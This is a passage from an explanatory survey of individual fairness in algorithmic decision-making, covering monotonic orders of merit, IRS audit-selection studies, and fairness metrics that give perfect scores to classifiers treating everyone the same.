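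- Treatment can be the same for everyone, so that *t* = *k*. This suits cases where worthiness is irrelevant, such as the penalty for a killing, which should not depend on whether the killer or the victim was rich.
- In general, treatment can be any monotonic function of worthiness. Such a function may have steps and plateaus, like a tax rate that rises in brackets and stops rising above a certain income.

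Anyone who wants unequal people always to receive unequal treatment needs a strictly monotonic function, which has no plateaus.

Take the three taxpayers from Ilvento's example, and let worthiness be ability to pay: 0 for the poor person, 0.5 for the middle earner and 1 for the rich person. Mathematicians also call a function monotonic if it only falls, so somebody has to add that the tax rate should rise with ability to pay. With that addition, the definitions give these results:

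| Tax rates (poor, middle, rich) | Proportional | Monotonic | Strictly monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0, 0.3, 0.35 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0, 0.3, 0.3 | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | fails | passes | fails |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | fails | fails | fails |

The last row is the reversed tax, which satisfied even the strictest formula based on distances. An order excludes it at once.

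Only a strictly monotonic function guarantees unequal treatment of unequals, although Bothmann and colleagues write that a monotonic function does. A flat tax is monotonic but treats everyone the same, as does a university that rejects every applicant. Even a strictly monotonic function can assign rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, because the differences can be arbitrarily small.

Proportionality requires much more. Every difference in treatment must be *k* times the difference in worthiness. This is the equal-ratio form with a direction and a fixed starting point. Because the starting point is fixed, proportionality can detect High Risk, Fleisher's example of a system that raises every risk score by the same amount. If scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 match the defendants' actual risks, adding 0.3 makes them 4, 2 and 1.6 times too high, so they are no longer proportional to risk.

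Monotonicity doesn't limit how differently two people can be treated. A credit score cutoff of 620 is monotonic, even though it gives applicants with 619 and 621 points opposite results. An order of merit can therefore supplement the Lipschitz condition but can't replace it.

### Never favouring the less qualified

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) applies an order of merit when the decision-maker doesn't yet know who is better. In each round, a lender sees one applicant from each of *k* groups, lends to one and observes the result. An applicant's quality is the lender's expected payoff from the loan. The lender may give one applicant a higher chance of a loan than another only if the first has higher quality, and with high probability it must follow this rule in every round.

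Equally qualified applicants must then have equal chances. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the rule, as it does the Lipschitz condition. A lender that knew everyone's quality could also satisfy the rule by always lending to the best applicant, so the rule never conflicts with a fully informed lender's interests. But it allows an applicant with an expected payoff of 0.81 to get the loan for certain while one with 0.80 has no chance.

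It is hard to learn who is better. Suppose the lender estimates from its records that one group's repayment rate is between 60% and 72%, a second group's is between 70% and 82%, and a third's is between 80% and 92%. The lender can be confident that the third group is better than the first. But the middle range overlaps both others, so the middle group might be as good as the third or as bad as the first. The lender can't safely favour the third group over the middle one, or the middle one over the first, so it has to give all three the same chance.

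Joseph and colleagues proved that this caution slows learning. With *k* groups, an ordinary learning method needs a number of rounds proportional to *k* before its average loss, compared with always choosing the best group, starts to shrink. A fair method can need a number proportional to *k*³. For ten groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constant factors. For some kinds of applicant records, the delay grows exponentially with the number of facts in the record.

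A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), extends the rule to large pools of applicants that nobody has sorted by race or sex, and to employers who hire several people at once. As before, the algorithm can't favor anyone until it is certain that they are better. So a rule designed to respect merit can require a lender to treat different people alike for a long time, because the lender doesn't yet know how they differ.

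### A minimum difference with a direction

An order also makes a minimum difference much easier to handle, because it removes the either-or choice that a linear program can't express. Once somebody decides that Alma should have a better chance than Bruno, the minimum gap is a single linear inequality, such as *a* − *b* ≥ 0.1. The average of two rules that satisfy this inequality also satisfies it, so tossing a coin to choose between them can no longer erase the difference.

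Under the Lipschitz condition alone, the government that cared only about its popularity chose tax rates of 0, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the rates must now also rise with ability to pay, by at least half of each distance:

- *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≥ 0.25
- *t*₃ − *t*₂ ≥ 0.25
- *t*₃ − *t*₁ ≥ 0.5

One of the government's best choices is then 0, 0.25 and 0.5. It loses a quarter of a point of support instead of gaining half a point, but the tax is no longer perverse.

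These limits never contradict each other if worthiness lies between 0 and 1 and the distance between two people is the difference in their worthiness, because giving each person a treatment equal to their worthiness then satisfies every limit.

This convenience comes from assuming that worthiness is a single number. That puts everyone on a line, where three different people can't all be equally far from one another. The assumption therefore rules out an equal distance between Farid, Greta and Hugo, the loan applicants with three different weaknesses, without solving the problem they pose. Bothmann and colleagues allow worthiness to combine several features, but a formula has to turn them into one number before anyone compares treatments.

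This may be harmless for a lender that cares only about repayment, but the formula discards information that matters to anyone who also cares about the kind of weakness.

### Vertical equity and American tax audits

Economists distinguish between horizontal equity, which means treating equals alike, and vertical equity, which means treating unequal people differently in appropriate ways. The Lipschitz condition is a rule of horizontal equity. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studies vertical equity in tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

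They started from a mismatch between whom the IRS audited and who understated their tax. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million. Yet random audits showed that the share of taxpayers who understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income, and that the average understatement was largest among the top tenth of earners.

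The IRS and the Treasury gave the researchers two sets of anonymised records. One held 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked each return line by line. The other held all 791,900 audits that the IRS selected for suspected errors in 2014. The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the researchers simulated audits of the top 0.644%, or about 1.1 million people when scaled to the population.

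They compared several kinds of model. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple method similar to the one the IRS has historically used, classifies returns with a weighted sum of their features. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. They used all three to predict whether a taxpayer had misreported (classification) and, in a separate test, used the two tree-based methods to predict the amount (regression). The last row of the table shows an imaginary model that knows the true amounts.

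| Method | Where the audits fell | Revenue ($ billion) | Audits with no substantial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | roughly rising with income | 6.07 | 12.8% |
| Random forest, classification | lower-middle and middle incomes, none in the top fifth | 3.05 | 3.5% |
| Gradient boosting, classification | mostly the fourth to eighth tenths | 4.05 | 4.2% |
| Random forest, monotonic audit rates | equal rates from the fourth tenth upwards | 3.00 | 4.0% |
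| Random forest, regression | nearly monotonic | 10.22 | 23.3% |
| Gradient boosting, regression | nearly monotonic | 10.20 | 20.0% |
| Perfect knowledge | rising with income | 29.40 | 0% |

The more accurate classifiers moved audits away from the rich. Black and colleagues suggest that misreports by people with lower incomes may be easier to predict, so a model that selects near-certain cases selects theirs.

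Standard group fairness methods did not help much. Training the random forest to give each tenth of the income scale the same audit rate still left the final rates unequal, because the method adjusts predictions for everyone and the IRS audits only the very top of the list. Training it to catch misreporters at the same rate in every tenth cut revenue to $0.69 billion. Also requiring equal audit rates for honest taxpayers cut it to $0.53 billion.

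They then imposed monotonicity directly, with a linear program that allowed no tenth a lower audit rate than the one below it. This cost only about $50 million, but the cheapest solution gave every tenth from the fourth upwards the same rate. A strictly monotonic rule would have forbidden equal rates, though tiny increases would have satisfied it. The rule also applies to group averages, so it doesn't protect individual taxpayers within a tenth.

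Predicting amounts more than tripled the random forest's revenue and brought its audit rates close to those of the perfect model without any fairness constraint. It changed what made someone worth auditing, from the probability of a misreport to its expected size. This change mattered far more than the requirement that treatment rise with income.

But more than a fifth of the random forest's audits found nothing substantial, and the audits cost $500 million, four times the average of $125 million that the researchers estimated for 2010 to 2014. Audits in the top tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, which the IRS conducts by post. When the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the best return per dollar, almost all of them fell on people with lower incomes.

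Black and colleagues doubt that audit rates should always rise strictly with income. They base their case for monotonicity on the observed pattern of misreporting, not on a full analysis of people's welfare. Such an analysis would include the burden of an audit on the taxpayer, its deterrent effect, and alternatives such as higher tax rates or penalties. These considerations can conflict. Audits of rich people are often more involved, but an audit that freezes a refund can leave a poor family unable to pay the rent. The random audits are also known to miss some evasion by high earners.

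### What has followed

Boning, Hendren and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing analysis. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2025), they estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. Much of the money comes later, because audited people pay more tax in the following years. Boning and colleagues found that this effect raises at least three times as much as the audit itself and is fairly similar across incomes.

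This seems to contradict the finding that audits of poorer people give the best return. But the earlier simulation selected the individual tax returns with the highest predicted yield per dollar and ignored later payments, whereas Boning and colleagues studied audits the IRS actually carried out. Their results strengthen the case for auditing the rich more, but they don't show that the audit rate should rise with every step up in income.

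In another study, Stanford researchers including Elzayn examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Nearly 80% of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers with low or moderate incomes. Most of this gap could remain even if audit rates rose perfectly with income, which makes it a failure of horizontal equity.

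The IRS doesn't record race or use it to select audits, but in a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) accepted the general finding and promised to focus more on evasion by the wealthy. It also planned substantially fewer postal audits of the earned income tax credit and similar benefits. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) reported that the agency had stopped taking a fixed number of these cases, now chose the most productive ones as returns came in, and was piloting two alternative ways of selecting them.

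*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a report by the Treasury's watchdog, confirmed the reduction but found that the IRS had no results yet from its efforts and still had to define its process for reducing racial disparity.

The agency's audit and collection staff fell by almost 10,000 between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and its audit revenue dropped from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. If the simulations with a fixed budget are a guide, an agency with less money will be more inclined to choose cheap audits of people with low incomes.

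### Unfair treatment needs a victim

Ben-David and colleagues want every violation of individual fairness to leave finite evidence, and they add that this evidence should show who suffered. When the Lipschitz condition fails for two people, it shows only that their treatment differs too much. A court, or anyone trying to put things right, would ask which of them was worse off. Answering requires a ranking of decisions, such as a loan being better than a refusal. The rule of Joseph and colleagues needs this ranking as well as an order of merit, which ranks people.

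They prove that the direction is also necessary for detecting harm to groups. Suppose two equally qualified applicants come from different groups, and only one gets a loan. Without an order on decisions, the violation counts once for each group, so both groups have the same number of violations. Ranking a loan above a refusal identifies the rejected applicant as the victim, so the harm is counted only for that applicant's group.

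Counting victims can also show that a remedy is bad. If a university accepts one of 100 nearly identical applicants, the other 99 have a complaint. The smallest change that makes the decisions consistent is to reject the accepted applicant too, which helps nobody.

Ben-David and colleagues let each person rank outcomes in their own order. This suits the three kinds of loan designed for Farid, Greta and Hugo. Each had a 0.6 chance of getting the loan that fitted their own weakness, so none of them would want to swap, even though their treatments were 0.4 apart.

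They restate the rule about merit more strictly than Joseph and colleagues did. Under their formula, a decision is unfair if a better qualified person does no better than a less qualified one, so treating unequal people equally is a violation. If decisions are yes or no, no rule could then treat three people of different merit fairly, because two of them must get the same answer. The strictness may be a slip. If the formula is combined with the ranking they suggest for yes-or-no predictions, any decision about two equally qualified people would also be a violation.

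### Merit shaped by past injustice

Fleisher objects that oppressive social structures affect who has merit, so a method that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the biases that fairness research is meant to reduce. In his example of a discriminatory university, racism on campus holds black students back. If merit means expected success, then under such a method the university must not give a black applicant a better chance than a white applicant whom it expects to do better. The Lipschitz condition is more flexible because it allows a limited difference in either direction.

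Joseph and colleagues let the link between a person's record and their quality vary between groups. For example, a test score might count for less among wealthy applicants who can pay for tutors. This corrects a misleading measure of merit, but it doesn't help when injustice has lowered a person's actual expected success.

Bothmann and colleagues propose judging people by how worthy they would be in a fictitious world where protected attributes such as race have no causal effects. For example, if discrimination left someone with a poorer education, which raised their predicted risk of reoffending, a court would use the risk they would have had without the discrimination. Researchers have to approximate this world by altering the data.

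This reply answers the objection in principle, and it can justify extra points for disadvantaged applicants. But nobody can observe the fictitious world, and people will disagree about which effects to remove. Bothmann and colleagues accept that society has to negotiate which ones, since a person's education rarely has a single cause. Until it does, a plain monotonic rule is safer than a strict one because it lets a well-meaning university treat the two applicants equally.

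### Qualities without a single ranking

When there is no agreed way to combine several qualities into one number, a decision-maker can use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of people and leaves others unranked. One simple version ranks one person above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

This deals with Fleisher's two university applicants, Bridget the volunteer and Claire the science prizewinner. Suppose a third applicant, Diane, has the same record as Claire but a test score of 1300 instead of 1320. Claire ranks above Diane, and Bridget is unranked against both. Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it a tie, and Fleisher worried that partial rankings by similarity would confuse the two.

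A binary classifier can respect any partial order among a finite number of people, and can even give everyone a strictly higher chance than those ranked below them, because any such order can be extended to a complete ranking. Nothing like the three-person impossibility arises. Farid, Greta and Hugo are unranked relative to one another, since each is better than the others in one respect and worse in another. Mona, an applicant with none of their weaknesses, ranks above all three, and the lender could give her a 0.6 chance and each of them 0.4.

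The order also allows the lender to give Farid 0.4 and the other two 0.2, because it doesn't limit how differently unranked people are treated. The more qualities count, the fewer pairs there are in which one person is better on all of them, so more pairs go unranked. The Lipschitz condition still limits the gaps between the three, but neither rule determines whether the lender should treat them differently.

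Ben-David and colleagues suggest another rule that needs no complete ranking. If a decision-maker accepts several people, it must also accept anyone whose qualities are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose three specialists each score 0.8 in a different skill and 0.2 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.4 in all three. The generalist's scores are the average of the specialists', so a company that interviews all three specialists must also interview the generalist. The rule protects people like the generalist, but a company can satisfy it by interviewing only one of the specialists, or nobody.

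## Whether methods in use check that different people are kept apart

Widely used measures of individual fairness give a perfect score to a company that interviews nobody. A measure's formula shows whether it has this weakness. Let *d* be the distance between two people and *D* the gap between their treatments. A one-sided measure counts only gaps that are too large, with a formula such as max(0, *D* − *d*). A two-sided measure also counts gaps that are too small, with a formula such as |*D* − *d*|. If a classifier treats everyone the same, *D* is 0 for every pair. The one-sided formula then gives 0, a perfect score, while the two-sided formula gives *d*, a penalty that grows with the difference between the two people.

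Many measures leave *d* out of the formula and use it only to find each person's nearest neighbours. The consistency score in AIF360, IBM's toolkit of fairness measures, compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for their neighbours, five by default:

1 − average over all people of |own prediction − neighbours' average prediction|.

If everyone gets the same prediction, the consistency score is 1, the maximum. Averaging the neighbours' predictions before making the comparison can also hide large gaps. For example, an applicant with a 0.5 chance of a loan counts as perfectly consistent when their four nearest neighbours have chances of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

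### Ten applicants and five rules

Suppose seven loan applicants would repay and three would default. The metric sets the distance between two applicants to 0 if both would repay or both would default, and to 0.8 otherwise. The table compares five rules, with consistency based on two neighbours.

| Chance of a loan (repayers, defaulters) | Pairs that violate the Lipschitz condition | Consistency | Accuracy | AUC | Distance kept |
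|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 of 45 | 1 | 70% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1, 0.9 | 0 of 45 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 of 45 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 of 45 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 21 of 45 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Accuracy is the expected share of correct decisions. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a better chance of a loan than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. The last column shows the gap between the two sets divided by their distance, capped at 100%.

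The Lipschitz audit fails only the rule that makes no mistakes. The rule that approves everyone passes, and its accuracy of 70% might not cause concern, because most applicants repay. Its AUC of 0.5 does reveal the problem, but AUC jumps to 1 as soon as repayers have any advantage. The distance kept shows how small that advantage is but not who has it, so the fourth rule, which favours defaulters, gets the maximum score. An auditor therefore needs the distance kept together with accuracy or AUC.

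### Penalties for lost distance

Some methods do penalise changes of distance in both directions. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, apply the rule mentioned earlier that transforming people's records must nearly preserve the distances between them. The original distances leave out protected attributes such as sex. In training, the fairness penalty is the sum over all pairs of

(new distance − old distance)².

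Changing the distance between two applicants from 0.4 to 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty, and so does changing it from 0.4 to 0.7. The method replaces each record with a weighted average of 10, 20 or 30 typical profiles, and it chooses the profiles to keep both this penalty and the loss of information low.

The experiments, however, used a score that measures only whether similar people get similar predictions. Lahoti and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the transformed records and measured how much each person's prediction differed from those of their ten nearest neighbours. The next table shows the results when they tuned one version of the method for this consistency score alone. The first figure in each cell is for the original records and the second is for the transformed ones.

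| Data | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.52 | 0.84 → 0.97 |
| Census incomes | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| German credit files | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 0.99 |

Consistency became almost perfect, but the classifiers ended up ranking people barely better than chance. Accuracy on the credit files hardly changed because about 70% of them belong to one class, so predicting that class for everyone would be right about 70% of the time. On the census data, an accuracy of 0.76 is roughly what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

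The two-sided penalty didn't prevent this because it applies only to the records, not the predictions. Lahoti and colleagues also included a penalty weight of 0 in the settings they searched, so tuning for consistency could switch the penalty off. They regard such extreme settings as degenerate and recommend balancing consistency against AUC. With that balance, consistency on the credit files rose to 0.85 and AUC fell to 0.59.

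High consistency doesn't prove that a method has erased the differences between people, either. In 57 searches on the German job portal Xing, iFair reached a consistency of 1.00, yet its rankings still agreed moderately with the candidates' qualifications (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is full agreement). The consistency score alone can't distinguish this result from one in which all candidates are scored nearly the same.

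Ahn and Lin (2019), in *FairSight*, built a visual tool for people who rank applicants. It calculates the distortion of each pair:

|distance between the two records − distance between the two ranks|.

A coloured matrix shows the distortion of every pair, so a user can find dissimilar people whom the ranking placed close together. However, the matrix uses the same colour for similar people whom the ranking placed far apart.

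FairSight's summary score for individual fairness drops the two-sided formula. It takes the average difference in rank between each person and only their four nearest neighbours, as a share of the whole list, and subtracts it from 1. Suppose 15 applicants form three groups of five: strong, middling and weak. Strong and weak applicants are 1 apart, and middling ones are 0.5 from both. The score is 0.87 whether the groups are ranked strong, middling, weak or strong, weak, middling, because each group still fills five consecutive places. Distortion would change, however. If we divide differences in rank by 15, the average distortion between strong and weak applicants rises from 0.33 in the first ranking to 0.67 in the second.

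Even distortion does not capture differences in features that the user has removed. In a case study with 250 German credit files, an imagined analyst removes sex, then marital status, and then bank account status, which Ahn and Lin call a qualification. FairSight calculates distances from the remaining features. Two applicants who differ only in account status therefore have a distance of 0, and ranking them side by side no longer counts as a distortion.

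Ahn and Lin also asked 20 people, mostly graduate students, to try FairSight and Google's What-If Tool on a lending task. On nine questions that both tools could answer, participants found the right information 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with the Google tool. This is evidence that people can read the display, but the study didn't measure whether their rankings kept different applicants apart.

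### Smoothing scores across a network

More recent work often reduces unfairness by making similar people's scores more alike. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) links similar people in a network and lets their scores spread along the links, as heat spreads through metal.

A simplified version shows the risk. Alma, Bruno and Clara have chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only Bruno is linked to both of the others. Each round replaces each person's chance with the average of their own and those of the people they are linked to, so the first round gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Every round halves the gap between Alma and Clara, although no link joins them, yet a one-sided measure never gets worse.

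Two of the paper's measures of individual fairness don't penalise treating different people the same, so a classifier that gives everyone the same score gets a perfect 0 on both. The first divides the difference between two people's scores by the distance between them, for every pair, and reports the 99th percentile. The second, inconsistency, is 1 minus the consistency score, so lower is better. Across the German credit, COMPAS and census data, linking people to their nearest neighbours reduced inconsistency by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary logistic regression. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and the first measure hardly changed.

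Pérez-Peralta and colleagues choose between settings by taking accuracy and subtracting the inconsistency and the difference in positive predictions between two groups. But a constant classifier does well on this criterion too. On the German data it would score about 0.70 − 0 − 0 = 0.70, while a classifier with 76% accuracy, a group difference of 0.05 and an inconsistency of 0.05 would score 0.66.

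Their third measure, generalised entropy, counts each prediction as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula then simplifies to

½ × (1/accuracy − 1),

which is about 0.21 for the constant classifier and 0.16 for the other one. So this measure does prefer the classifier that distinguishes between people, but only because it is accuracy in another form. The published results are also hard to reconcile with the formula. On average, entropy and accuracy both fell for all five types of network, whereas lower accuracy should raise entropy.

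### How the tolerance changes the verdict

Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, audit models that make several predictions at once, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. Their audit draws pairs of patients at random, takes a score for one task from the first patient and a score for another task from the second, and averages

max(0, gap between the scores − δ).

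The audit penalises only score gaps larger than the tolerance δ, which is the same for every pair of patients, however different they are. With δ at 0.275, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 add 0.425 to the total even if one patient is dying and the other is nearly well. The audit can therefore penalise a model for scoring different patients differently, as well as miss cases where the model scores them too similarly.

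Ding and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that researchers often derive the tolerance δ from distances inside the model being tested. A model that spreads its internal representations further apart then gets a larger tolerance and looks fairer, even if its predictions are no more consistent. On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, δ ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four training methods.

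Differences in the tolerance, δ, substantially affect both the measured bias and how methods rank. For one training method, GradNorm, the measured bias was 0.283 with δ at 0.15 and 0.093 with δ at 0.45. On a second hospital database, eICU, replacing each method's own tolerance with a shared one of 0.06 moved another method, CATS, from last of seven to first and the previous winner to second.

Ding and colleagues recommend fixing one tolerance for each dataset before comparing methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but a method that gives everyone the same score still gets a perfect result. Their training method, ReLiF, cut the measured bias on a set of images to 0.006, compared with 0.214 for the next best method, and performed about as well on the tasks. That performance is weak evidence that the scores still differed, because for two of the three tasks the audited score was the strength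 of the model's internal signals, not its prediction. Training could therefore make the scores more alike without making the predictions worse.

### Equally useful recommendations

For recommender systems, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a score that averages, over all pairs of users,

similarity × difference in the quality of their recommendations.

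A lower score means a fairer system. Very dissimilar users hardly affect the score, and a system whose suggestions are equally useless to everybody gets a perfect 0. Experiments with seven recommenders and four datasets came close to this case. On the video data, the least effective recommender had the best fairness score. On three of the four datasets, the fairness ranking of the recommenders was nearly the reverse of their effectiveness ranking.

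A one-sided measure is easier to defend in recommendation than in lending. Users with different tastes should get different films, but few people would say they deserve recommendations of different quality. The score does not show whether all users get poor recommendations, but Rampisela and colleagues can detect this because they also report effectiveness.

### A requirement without a procedure

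*Metric-Fair Prompting* defines the problem as requiring different predictions for dissimilar pairs, but its method does not include this requirement. The method converts each of 1,273 medical exam questions into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairs it with the most similar other question. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then answers both together. It is instructed to pick out the decisive clinical facts, give similar cases similar scores and prefer consistent answers. If a question appears in several pairs and gets conflicting answers, the model is prompted again to reconsider.

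No step deliberately pairs dissimilar questions or compares their scores. The model normally returns only the letters of its answers, so the program can't check the Lipschitz condition for similar questions either. The procedure enforces only one difference, through the exam format, which requires the model to choose one of five options. If the model could label every option incorrect, 80% of its labels would be correct even though it hadn't answered any questions.

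Accuracy rose from 68% with one question at a time to 84% with pairs. The new prompt changed several things at once, and the experiment didn't test them separately, so seeing two related questions together, listing the key facts or reconsidering conflicting answers could each explain part of the gain. The paper reports no fairness score, so the gain isn't evidence that similar cases were treated more similarly or that dissimilar ones were still treated differently.

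None of these four recent papers directly measures how well a classifier keeps dissimilar people apart. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues could do so with almost no extra work, because they already divide each pair's difference in score by the distance between the two people. Besides the 99th percentile of this ratio, they could report the median, to show how much distance a classifier typically keeps, and the 1st percentile, to show where it loses the most. A constant classifier would get 0 on both. A low 1st percentile would not prove that a classifier was unfair, since with only two outcomes even the best rule may have to give some very different people similar scores.
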